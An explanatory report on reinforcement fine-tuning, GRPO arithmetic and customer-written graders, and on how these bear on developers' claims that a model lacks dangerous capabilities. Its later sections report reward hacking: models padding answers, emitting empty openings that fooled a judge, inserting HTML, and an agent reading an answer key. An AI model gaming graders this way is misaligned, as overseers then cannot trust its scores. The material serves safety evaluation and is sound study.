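# Reinforcement fine-tuning with customer-written graders and what it means for claims that a model lacks dangerous capabilities

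## Background: capability claims, fine-tuning and outcome-based training

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) trains a released language model further on a particular task. The model attempts the task many times, a program or a second model (the grader) scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Whoever runs the training supplies the grader and does not have to write example answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the standard method in commercial fine-tuning services, requires the customer to collect examples of good answers, which the model learns to reproduce.

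Both methods affect developers' arguments that a model is safe to release. The companies that build the most capable models test before release whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by attacking computer networks or developing a biological weapon. If the model does poorly on these tests, that counts as a reason to release it. But a customer who fine-tunes the model afterwards has a different model from the one the company tested, and how much the two differ depends on what the fine-tuning can add.

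### The inability argument

Engineers in nuclear energy, aviation and rail write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes what one could look like for AI. Its simplest building block is the inability argument, which claims that a model is not capable enough to cause a given severe harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) states this claim as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". A model that could explain an attack but declines to does not meet the last condition, and neither does a model whose dangerous answers a filter blocks before they reach the user, so developers who rely on refusals or filters need a different argument.

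A developer might worry that a model could turn an amateur into a competent intruder. To test this, the developer collects capture-the-flag exercises (puzzles in which the solver has to find a string hidden in a target computer system) and uses the score of apprentices in computer security as the threshold. Amateurs then attempt the exercises with the model's help and score below the threshold. The developer concludes that the model does not lift an amateur to the level of an apprentice, and that on this count it is safe to release. Goemans and colleagues built their template around a similar case. They start with the easiest kinds of harm because they reason that a model too weak for those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere.

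Clymer and colleagues spell out several assumptions needed to conclude from a low score that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A red team (people who try to think like attackers) must have found the ways someone could use the model to cause the harm, with roughly the ingenuity of real adversaries. The evaluation must test tasks that any such plan would require, so that failing them rules the plan out. The model must fail even after evaluators fine-tune it to succeed, and their fine-tuning must be good enough to bring out whatever ability is there. The model must also remain incapable while people use and modify it. If any of these assumptions is false, an evaluator can report the score correctly and still be wrong about the danger.

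In the early years, developers relied on the inability argument more than on any other, according to Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024). The example safety case in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also rests on an inability argument, divided into red lines that the developer must show the model has not crossed. Clymer and colleagues did not expect the argument to last, because they thought a model able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some of the dangerous capabilities.

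### Elicitation

Showing that a model lacks a capability is much harder than showing that it has one, because a single success proves the capability but a failed test has more than one possible explanation. The model may be unable to do the task, or the evaluators may have prompted it badly, given it no tools or stopped too soon. Elicitation is the work evaluators do to rule out such shortcomings in the testing and bring out a model's full ability. Goemans and colleagues list the usual methods as better prompts, tools such as a web browser, scaffolding (software around the model that lets it act over many steps) and fine-tuning. At the most demanding standard, evaluators keep iterating until further work brings little improvement. How demanding to be depends on the adversary, since a state's efforts are much harder to match than an amateur's.

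In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues called SFT the "gold standard" for inability arguments. They wanted evaluators to try reinforcement learning as well, but thought a failed attempt was weaker evidence of inability, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever good behaviour happens to turn up and does not directly push a model to explore intelligently. Their judgement predates most of the work that made reinforcement learning on language models so effective. It also doesn't address how much an outsider gains when the training succeeds.

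Goemans and colleagues noticed a weakness in SFT itself. A model may be unable to learn the evaluators' method for a task but still be able to do the task by a method they did not think of. Training that scores results and leaves the method to the model is one way to look for such methods.

### Why the claim describes the model as tested

Fine-tuning a model changes it, so its old test scores do not carry over by default. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues list among their assumptions that the model stays incapable when modified, such as when someone downloads it and trains it on data that brings out new capabilities. They suggest two remedies. The developer can keep monitoring the model's abilities after release, which works only while the developer controls the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Or the developer can forecast how far the abilities might grow and show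 a margin of safety by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task and finding that it fails those too.

So a careful inability argument does contain a statement about retraining, but the low score does not support that statement, and the developer has to support it separately. How hard that is depends on the downstream actors, meaning anyone other than the developer who adapts a released model. They include a firm that pays for a fine-tuning service, and a university group or a criminal working on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. A service provider can inspect the training data or turn a customer away. Once the parameters are public, nobody can effectively withdraw the model, as Goemans and colleagues point out. They conclude that its safety case may need more foresight than that of a model that stays on the developer's servers.

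Some claims are much broader. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", and supports it with evidence that safety training makes the model refuse disallowed requests. Refusals are evidence about what a model will do, and under the stricter definition of Goemans and colleagues they are a safeguard, which an inability argument cannot rely on. To support the broader claim, a developer would have to retrain the model as a determined outsider might and then test it again, or leave a margin wide enough to cover what such an outsider could achieve.

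*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critical review of safety cases for AI, finds that writers on alignment mostly treat a safety case as an argument that a system is safe to deploy, and that some tie it to a fixed "deployment window". Meanwhile, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability gains come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. One technique it names is refining a model for a specific task, which downstream actors can also do.

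### Copying answers, and being scored on them

A developer builds a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous amount of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and reason through problems. A customer who fine-tunes the model adds a much smaller round of training on narrower material.

Most researchers use "base model" to mean a model that has only been pretrained, as Lambert (2025) does in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. OpenAI's customer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, uses it for whatever model the customer starts from, including one that has already had a great deal of post-training. From here on, "base model" means the model as it stands before the customer's fine-tuning, because that is the relevant starting point for judging what the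 fine-tuning adds.

Suppose an accounting firm has 500 tax questions, each with an amount that its accountants agree is right, and wants a model that answers such questions reliably. With SFT, an accountant writes out a full answer to each question, with working. Training then raises the probability, token by token, that the model would write what the accountant wrote. After enough examples, the model's answers look like the accountant's, which is useful, especially for format and tone. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from post-training, argues that imitation "can reach anything you can demonstrate", but nothing that you can only judge. If so, a model that imitates the accountant would become, at best, as good as the accountant.

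With RFT the firm supplies the same tax questions and the correct amounts, but doesn't show how to work them out. The model tries each question several times, reasoning in its own way. The grader, which in this case can be a few lines of code, compares the final amount with the correct one and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. If three of eight attempts are right, training makes answers like those three more likely and answers like the other five less likely. The model then tries again.

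Interconnects' *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses*, written when the service was new, lists three things the customer supplies: training data, separate validation data to check that the model has not just adapted to the training questions, and a definition of the grader. OpenAI's guide adds that the method suits tasks on which qualified experts working independently should arrive at the same answer, and that a lucky guess should not earn the reward, so a question that asks for an exact amount is better than one that asks for yes or no. The tax questions follow this advice.

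OpenAI reported in *Fine-tuning updates*, a staff post on its developer forum, that a company called Accordance had used RFT for tax and accounting work and improved the model's performance by 40%. The post doesn't name the test or give the starting score, so the figure is evidence of customer satisfaction but little else.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the two approaches by the source of their training material. SFT uses pairs of prompts and expert answers, while reinforcement learning updates the model from its own output. Lambert adds that SFT normally passes over the examples once or twice, whereas reinforcement learning against known answers may pass over the same small set hundreds or thousands of times. With that much repetition, a behaviour that works only occasionally in the starting model has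 time to become dependable.

The abbreviation RFT causes some confusion because it can also stand for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, as it does in *Is it RL or Data?* (2026). In that method, the model generates many answers, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the model learns from the rest by ordinary supervised training. The paper compares this method with reinforcement fine-tuning, so its RFT figures do not describe reinforcement fine-tuning.

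### Where outcome-based training came from

By late 2026, outcome-based training is established practice. Lambert describes projects from 2022 and 2023, such as STaR and TRICE, that already rewarded language models for correct final answers. *Tulu 3* (November 2024), a report on an openly documented training recipe by a team that included Lambert, named the approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Until then, the usual practice was to train a separate reward model to predict which answers people would prefer. The Tülu team replaced the reward model with a program that checks answers. Earlier work had kept to mathematics, but the team also rewarded the model for following instructions that a program can check.

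A month later OpenAI announced an RFT research programme, an early trial for selected organisations, and recommended the method for tasks with a "correct" answer that is easy to check. The Decoder reported from the launch that the small model o1-mini had, after RFT, beaten the larger o1 at identifying genes from patients' symptoms, though this was OpenAI's own demonstration. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that gained its reasoning ability from large-scale RLVR, and described the training method, which other developers soon followed. OpenAI later offered RFT on its reasoning model o4-mini to verified organisations, and has since closed its fine-tuning platform to new users.

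### Three questions

How reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) affects an inability argument depends on three questions. The first is whether RFT gives larger gains than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If it does not, an evaluator who has already tried SFT on the dangerous tasks has done most of the necessary testing.

RFT can only reinforce answers that the model itself has produced, so its gains may be limited by what the base model can already do. OpenAI's guide warns customers that a model with a 0% success rate on a task cannot improve on it this way. If that holds generally, a model that entirely lacks a dangerous skill might not be able to gain it through RFT. But a model that succeeds once in twenty attempts will fall below most thresholds, and a grader can still reward its occasional successes.

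The remaining question is whether developers' published assessments account for RFT at all. Outside reviewers already grade companies on the broader issue. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes a criterion for how a company factors post-training improvements into its assessments of what a model can do.

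## How scores become changes in the model

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) repeats a cycle that OpenAI's guide describes as sample, grade, update. Some sets of scores change the model a great deal and others leave it unchanged, so whether a customer's training can strengthen a weak ability depends on the scores.

### One training step

In the accounting firm example, the training program draws a batch of the 500 tax questions, say 16. The model attempts each question 8 times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ, which gives 128 rollouts. The grader scores all of them. The program then calculates each rollout's advantage, a number that is positive if its reward is above the average for attempts at the same question and negative if it is below. It adjusts the model's weights (its parameters) so that rollouts with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages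 less likely. The adjusted model then attempts the next batch.

The program also runs the model on the validation questions from time to time. OpenAI's guide describes the validation score as steadier than the training score, because each training step uses different questions and an easy batch can look like progress. OpenAI's service saves a copy of the model at each validation and keeps the three with the best scores.

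The sizes in this example match those in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026), which used 16 prompts a step and groups of 8 to train a small model to diagnose faults in computing jobs. Commercial steps can be larger. OpenAI published the log of one, the tenth of twenty, and its token counts imply about 500 rollouts averaging 3,330 reasoning tokens each. Sampling took 227 seconds, the weight update 402 and validation 102, so the step lasted about twelve minutes.

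The method works in large part because it samples new answers at every step. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared two ways of learning from a model's own correct answers. One collected all the answers from the starting model, and the other kept collecting new ones from the model as it trained. The results were similar early on, but the new answers gave clearly better results later, once the model had changed more from its starting version.

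### The formula behind the update

Reinforcement learning researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule for choosing what to do next, and the update follows the policy gradient, the direction of change that raises the policy's average reward. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive the common training algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization) from it step by step. When the reward arrives only at the end of a rollout, the policy gradient is

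$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} (R - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, and J(θ) is the average reward the model earns with them. The symbol ∇ with subscript θ gives the direction of weight change that increases the quantity after it fastest, and 𝔼 is the average over the model's sampled rollouts. T is the number of tokens in a rollout, a with subscript t is the token the model wrote at position t, and s with subscript t is everything before that token, including the prompt. The function π gives the probability the model assigned to the token. R is the rollout's reward, and b is the baseline that the reward has to exceed.

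For each token, the formula takes the change in weights that would make that token more likely and multiplies it by R − b, the reward minus a baseline. If the reward is above the baseline, the weights move in that direction, and if it is below, they move in the opposite direction. Subtracting the baseline makes the estimate much less noisy. It leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one and no change can raise them all.

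A good baseline is the reward the model can expect on that particular question. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict it, and the second model is usually about as large as the first. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, which avoids that expense by using the average reward of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

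G is the number of rollouts in the group, rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's rewards are. The result, Aᵢ, is the advantage of rollout i, and it replaces R − b for every token in that rollout.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fits the same scheme. *DeepSeekMath* describes it as the case where every token has a weight of 1, whereas in RFT the weights depend on the grader.

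Two safeguards usually accompany the update, clipping and a KL penalty. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability any further once it has moved by more than a set fraction, often 20%, from its value when the model wrote the rollout. The KL penalty grows as the model's token probabilities drift from those of a reference copy, typically the model before this training. The DeepSeek team gave the penalty a weight of 0.04, while Sagtani and Garg set the weight to zero.

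### A group of eight

Suppose the model gets two of its eight attempts at a tax question right. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so the push towards the two correct attempts balances the push away from the other six.

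If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from those attempts. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Eight correct attempts also give zero advantages, but then the model has little left to learn on that question.

All the tokens in a rollout share one advantage. If a correct attempt includes an irrelevant calculation, training reinforces it as strongly as the step that found the right amount. *Learning from Failures* (2026) points out that a wrong attempt likewise gets the same negative advantage however much of it was correct, so an attempt that slips only in the last subtraction is penalized as much as one that is nonsense from the first line. Irrelevant passages turn up in both good and bad attempts, so these errors partly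 cancel, but only over many groups.

### When successes are rare

The chance that a group contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's success rate on the question, provided that the attempts are independent. For groups of eight and 16 prompts a step, the formula gives these figures:

| Success rate on each attempt | Groups of 8 with at least one success | Such groups in a step of 16 prompts |
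|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 9.1 |
| 5% | 34% | 5.4 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.13, or about one in eight steps |
| 0% | 0% | 0 |

At a success rate of 5%, a third of the groups contain a success that the training can learn from. At 0.1%, the program samples and grades about 1,000 rollouts for every group that contains a success. At that rate, a job the size of OpenAI's example, with 20 steps of about 500 rollouts each, would produce roughly ten successes in total.

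Larger groups are more likely to contain a success, but they don't reduce the average number of rollouts needed to get one. Lambert notes that GRPO often uses many samples per prompt because an attempt's advantage is only meaningful relative to the other attempts, and the DeepSeek team used 64. At a success rate of 0.1%, 6.2% of groups of 64 contain a success, compared with 0.8% of groups of 8, but each larger group takes eight times as many rollouts, so the average is still about 1,000 rollouts per success. For abilities that are weak rather than nearly absent, a moderate group is enough. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that with 16 attempts, 18.5% of groups fail completely at a success rate of 10%, and only 0.33% do at 30%.

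When a success does occur, it is often the only one in its group. In a group of eight, a lone success has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure has −0.38. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that this makes the update noisy, because the estimate of what success looks like often rests on one sample. If that sample was a lucky guess, training strengthens whatever reasoning came before it. *HPO* (2026) adds that the update then contains far more negative terms than positive ones, especially when the initial success rate is low and the groups are small. Negative terms push the model away from particular failures but not toward anything that works.

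*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) looked for this effect in actual training runs and found that checkpoints did worse when a larger share of the problems had no correct rollout (a correlation of −0.86). This fits the arithmetic, but it doesn't show which caused the other, since weaker models also fail more problems.

As OpenAI warns, RFT cannot improve a model whose true success rate is zero, because the advantages in every group are zero however long the job runs. But an evaluator can only estimate the true rate from a limited number of attempts. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing 100 attempts in a row, yet at that rate a step of 16 prompts contains more than one informative group on average. So a score of 0 out of 100 on a dangerous task is weak evidence that RFT could not start improving the model on that task.

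An average success rate also hides differences between questions. A model might solve a tenth of the tax questions half the time and never solve the rest, for an average of 5%. Training would then begin with the questions it sometimes solves. Mishra and colleagues make this point when they describe GRPO as a natural curriculum that concentrates on prompts at the edge of the model's ability. Whether the improvement spreads to the other questions depends on how much they have in common with the ones it sometimes solves.

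### Ways to obtain a signal

Much recent work tries to avoid wasting computation on groups with identical scores. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several approaches, including DAPO, an algorithm that discards such groups and samples replacements. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) stores rollouts with nonzero advantages and updates the model only when it has collected enough of them. These measures make each update more useful, but the program still has to sample the failures before it can discard them. *EP-GRPO* also covers an approach that builds advantages from the model's uncertainty about each token, which produces an update even when all scores are identical. But that uncertainty doesn't come from the grader, so it can't replace evidence that an answer was right.

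The customer can also change the scores by giving partial credit. Suppose the accounting firm awards a quarter of a point for each of four parts of a tax question, such as the taxable income and the deductions. Eight attempts that all miss the final amount might then score 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The best attempt now has an advantage of +1.98, the middle three +0.54 and the other four −0.90. With an all-or-nothing grader, every score and every advantage would have been zero. In an example of partial credit from OpenAI's guide, half the reward depends on an exact match and half on a second model's rating of the explanation between 0 and 1. *DeepSeekMath* also describes scoring every reasoning step and crediting each token with the normalised scores of the steps from that point on.

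To give partial credit, the firm has to know which intermediate results lead to a good answer, as well as the final amount. Grading step by step also requires a second model that can judge individual steps. Training will raise the partial score whether or not the final answers improve, which can lead to reward hacking, where the model collects points without doing the task as intended.

Partial credit does not guarantee a signal either, because the scores within a group still have to differ. Sagtani and Garg's grader gave fine-grained partial credit, but 60 steps of GRPO raised their model's score on the harder tasks only from about 0.31 out of 1 to 0.325. They trained one 3-billion-parameter model once, at a low learning rate, so a longer run might have done better. Their analysis of a copy that had first had SFT suggests that identical scores were one obstacle. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks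 this copy had not mastered, three attempts earned the same score. The model was making the same mistake each time, which comparing attempts within a group cannot correct.

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) advises starting with supervised fine-tuning, adding partial credit if the reward is stuck at zero, and making the reward depend on a correct answer if the model starts to game the combined score.

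A **curriculum** trains the model on easier tasks first, in the hope that the skill carries over to harder ones. If practice on simple tax returns raised the success rate on complicated ones from 0.1% to 1%, the share of informative groups among the complicated returns would rise almost tenfold, and training on them could start to make progress. The customer needs easier tasks that use the same skill, and has to know which tasks are easy for this particular model.

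Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured the difficulty of a mathematics problem by how many attempts a model needed to solve it. Problems solved at the first attempt counted as easy, and those still unsolved after 256 attempts counted as beyond the model's reach. They chose a range of difficulties for each round of training and included enough solvable problems to avoid batches full of failures. In each round they also trained the model on about 20 problems near its limit, using worked solutions written by a stronger model. After three rounds, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts had risen by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary outcome-based training had lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the training included the stronger model's solutions, the result doesn't show what the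 ordering of tasks achieved alone, and whether such gains amount to new abilities is a separate question.

To sort the problems, they made three sets of 256 attempts at each one, 768 in total, before each round. For the firm's 500 tax questions, that would mean 384,000 rollouts per round, almost forty times the number of training rollouts in a job the size of OpenAI's example. Fewer attempts per question would give a rougher ordering.

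Giving the model tools and many steps can make successes more common. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of repairing a fault in a program on each try, and can run the program's tests to see whether the repair worked. If a rollout has room for 20 independent tries, 18% of rollouts succeed, and 80% of groups of eight rollouts contain at least one success. These figures are optimistic because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so real tries aren't independent. Longer rollouts make success less common when every step has to go right. If a task has 20 such steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the task only 1.2% of the time.

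Long rollouts take more compute to sample, and a single final score has to cover everything the model did. Mishra and colleagues show that when tasks instead give rewards at several stages, GRPO's single baseline mixes rewards the model has already earned with those it can still influence, and the error grows with each stage. The DeepSeek team's step scoring leaves out rewards from earlier steps, but it also needs a way to judge each step.

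In *When Every Rollout Fails*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small open-weight models on two such tasks, repairing software and answering research questions by searching. One model averaged 83.7 turns per rollout on the software tasks. Plain GRPO raised the scores by only 3.7 to 5.2 percentage points. Hou and colleagues think this small gain is consistent with the number of groups in which every attempt failed.

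The remedy is to bring in a much larger model when every attempt in a group fails. The larger model reads one of the failed attempts, picks a point where it could still be rescued, and writes three short continuations from there. The model in training then tries to finish the task three times from the end of each continuation. If any of those tries succeeds, the continuation becomes a training example. Of the software tasks that the model had failed at the start, it learned to solve 18.9% with this method, compared with 8.1% with plain GRPO. The method requires a stronger model, up to nine additional rollouts for every failed group, and an environment that the program can return to an earlier state. An outsider who has all of these is no longer relying on the grader alone, and the base model's success rate becomes a poorer guide to what the training can achieve.

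### Training a small set of added parameters

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and trains a small set of added parameters. LoRA uses W + γBA in place of a weight matrix W, where A and B are much thinner matrices and γ is a fixed scaling number. The rank is the length of the shorter side of A and B, so at rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row.

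Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on mathematics problems, using a GRPO-like algorithm. LoRA reached the same final performance, even at rank 1. The lab had expected this from a rough count of information. An example answer in SFT carries information in every token, whereas a rollout in this kind of reinforcement learning yields about one bit, for success or failure. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which gives at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 LoRA for that model has about 3 million parameters. Mishra and colleagues found something consistent with this when they trained a model of 4 billion parameters on school mathematics. Each GRPO update moved the weights along only about two independent directions, whether the group had two, four or eight members.

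A yes-or-no grade gives at most one bit of information per rollout, and much less when success is rare. By the standard entropy formula, a rollout with a 1% chance of success gives about 0.08 bits on average, and one with a 0.1% chance gives about 0.01.

LoRA makes training cheaper and easier to run. Each training pass needs about two thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning and much less memory, and a single server can hold many customers' adapters (the added parameters) for the same underlying model. LoRA mostly saves work in the weight update, so it doesn't reduce the number of rollouts needed to find a rare success. It has to cover all the main layers of the model and needs a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) about ten times higher, which people who switch from full fine-tuning often forget, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA primer*. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without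 Regret* gives instructions for reproducing the lab's results with free software. In small experiments on models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, described in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) found that LoRA kept its accuracy without the KL penalty. Dropping the penalty removes the need to run the reference copy.

Someone who wants to retrain an open-weight model therefore has much less reason to adjust all its weights, although the lab tested models far smaller than the strongest ones now available. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the starting model still has to earn some reward, because otherwise its advantages carry no information and it won't learn anything.

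## Kinds of grader and how they fail

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) trains a model to get higher scores from a grader, so the model learns a task only as well as the grader measures it. OpenAI's *Graders* is the fullest public description of what customers can write, although OpenAI is now retiring the feature along with its fine-tuning platform. *Graders* describes four basic types and a way to combine them.

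### What a customer can write

A string check compares the model's answer with a reference and returns 1 or 0. The customer can require an exact match or accept any answer that contains the reference. The accounting firm could use this for its tax questions, but an exact match would fail "£12,480" if the reference were "12480". The firm would have to tell the model which format to use.

A text similarity grader scores how closely the wording of an answer matches the reference. It tolerates small differences in spelling, but it can also reward a wrong answer that looks like the right one. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), a worked example on medical questions, begins with a grader that weights text similarity at 85% and an exact match at 15%. This grader gave 0.82 to "gallstone ileus" when the reference was "gall stone ileus", the same condition, but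 it also gave 0.48 to "hypopituitarism" when the reference was "pituitary adenoma", a different condition.

A model grader is a second model that reads the answer and returns a score, following instructions the customer writes. OpenAI allows nine of its own models as graders. A model grader can recognise that two differently worded answers mean the same thing, and it can rate qualities such as how sound an explanation is. It also makes mistakes, and every grading uses tokens.

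For a Python grader, the customer writes a function that receives the model's output, including any tool calls, along with the reference data for that question. The firm's function could pick out the final amount, allow a rounding difference of a pound and check that the listed deductions add up. If the function crashes, the attempt scores 0.

OpenAI runs this code in a closed environment with no network access. The code must be smaller than 256 kB, and each grading can use up to 2 minutes, 2 GB of memory, 1 GB of disk space and two processor cores. That is enough for arithmetic, checking the format of a document or running tests on a short program. The code can't look something up online, query the firm's own database, call a large language model or run a simulation that takes an hour.

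Customers can also combine several scores in one formula. In an example from OpenAI, the model extracts a name and an email address from a text. The grader allows small misspellings in the name but requires an exact email address, and the reward is the average of the two scores.

Microsoft offers RFT on OpenAI's o4-mini through its Foundry service. Microsoft (2026) advises customers to use the simplest grader that works and to prefer fixed rules to model graders, because rules are faster, cheaper and more reproducible. It also lists "endpoint-based" graders. The name suggests that the training service sends each answer to a server the customer runs, which would avoid most of the limits on Python code.

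### Graders that run a whole environment

Some tasks produce a result outside the model's answer. Suppose the firm wants an agent that prepares a tax return in its accounting software. OpenAI's service lets the model call tools during training, and a grader can check that it made the right calls. But a Python grader cannot open the software to check whether the saved return is correct.

Open frameworks let customers build the environment as well. In a developer guide to its NeMo Gym framework, NVIDIA describes an environment as a dataset of tasks, an agent harness (the software through which the model uses tools over many turns), a verifier (which produces the score) and a state (the condition of the files and systems as the agent changes them). An environment for mathematics may need only a program that checks the answer. One for long coding tasks may need a sandbox with files, tools, a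 limit on turns and a final suite of tests. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Super model with 21 verifiers and 37 datasets, which produced about 1.2 million rollouts.

Such a grader can score almost anything a computer can observe, but the customer has to build and maintain the environment and run it for every rollout. NVIDIA recommends starting with a reward of 1 or 0 and adding credit for intermediate steps only where those steps show real progress. It also advises scoring 50 to 100 outputs before training and checking the scores by hand.

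### A combined grader with numbers

OpenAI's example of partial credit weights an exact match and a judged explanation equally. The judge's rating is 1 for a fully correct explanation, 0.75 for one with minor omissions, 0.5 for one that is partly correct, 0.25 for one with serious errors and 0 for one that is wrong or irrelevant. If the accounting firm used the same formula, its grader would return these scores:

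| Attempt at a tax question | Exact match | Explanation rating | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right amount, sound explanation | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Right amount, badly explained | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Right amount, no explanation | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong amount, explanation that convinces the judge | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wrong amount, badly explained | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

A right answer with a bad explanation scores 0.625. A right answer with no explanation scores no higher than a wrong answer with an explanation that the judge wrongly rates as good.

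The judge has even more influence on hard questions. If all eight attempts get the amount wrong, they all score zero on the exact match, and their rewards differ only because of the explanation ratings. GRPO then divides by the spread of the rewards in the group, which cancels the factor of one half, so the judge has as much influence on that question as if it were the only grader.

The firm could avoid this by multiplying the exact match by (0.5 + 0.5 × rating). A right amount with a bad explanation would still earn 0.625, but a wrong amount would earn 0. However, the model would then learn nothing from a group with no right amounts.

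### When the questions are at fault

A grader can work exactly as the customer intended and still reward guessing, if the questions make guessing easy. Suppose the firm turns its tax questions into multiple choice with four options, and the model can work out one in ten. If it guesses the rest, it scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 32.5% on average. More than two thirds of its correct answers are then guesses, and training reinforces them along with the others. Signs of guessing are correct answers that don't follow from the model's reasoning, and a score that falls sharply when the options are removed. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* recommends adding more options or asking for short written answers.

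Skewed labels cause a similar problem. If the firm asks whether each of 100 expenses is deductible and the answer is yes for 90, a model that always answers yes scores 90%. Training can't improve it, because all its attempts at a given question earn the same reward. Scoring each label separately would reveal the problem, since the model would get 100% on yes and 0% on no. OpenAI advises customers to balance the labels or give rare ones more weight. If each "no" counted nine times as much, always answering yes would score only 50%.

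Sometimes the prompt reveals the answer. Sagtani and Garg built a benchmark for diagnosing faults in computing jobs. The model receives a broken configuration with extracts from the logs, and must identify the fault and correct the settings. The grader recalculates the right values by rule. In an early version, information attached to the prompts leaked the answers, and a simple heuristic that looked for keywords scored a perfect 1.000. After Sagtani and Garg closed the leak, the same heuristic scored 0.296, while GPT-4.1 mini, a mid-range model, scored 0.676. A model trained on the early version could have earned full marks without learning to diagnose anything. Running a simple heuristic like this one before training is an easy way to find such leaks.

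Agents with tools can also find answers in their surroundings. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which studied agents that improve their own prompts, describes a case where the optimising agent read the answer key.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the task, takes several forms. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining them into one rate, because fooling a judging model is a different behaviour from tampering with a test program.

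OpenAI's medical example shows how quickly a model can learn to exploit a grader in an ordinary customer's setup. OpenAI trained o4-mini on 100 questions that each asked for a single phrase. The reward did not improve with the text similarity grader, so OpenAI switched to GPT-4.1 as the judge, with a rubric that gave points for synonyms, diseases of the same family and overlapping words. Scores rose by as much as 20 to 30 percentage points, but the model had learned to pad its answers with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans, which gave it more chances to earn points.

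OpenAI rewrote the rubric to put 90% of the weight on medical meaning and added examples of good and bad answers. On 100 test questions, the retrained model averaged 0.72 under the new rubric, compared with 0.67 for the original o4-mini. This gain was much smaller, and it was measured by the same judge used in training. OpenAI generally advises comparing the grader's scores with those of human experts, because a model that has hacked the grader will get high scores from it and low scores from the experts.

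In other experiments the outputs were useless. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a model that stopped solving problems and produced only openings such as "Thought process:", which a 72-billion-parameter judge kept marking as correct. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small judging model replaced a rule-based checker for school mathematics. The judge's scores rose sharply, but accuracy on the test problems peaked early, and the model being trained filled its answers with brackets and HTML tags. A KL penalty prevented the worst of this.

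Training can reinforce a shortcut only after the model has produced it, as with a correct answer. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether this makes reward hacking predictable. For each shortcut, the paper multiplied how often the starting model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. If a shortcut appears in 2% of answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, a training step with 256 rollouts rewards it about three times.

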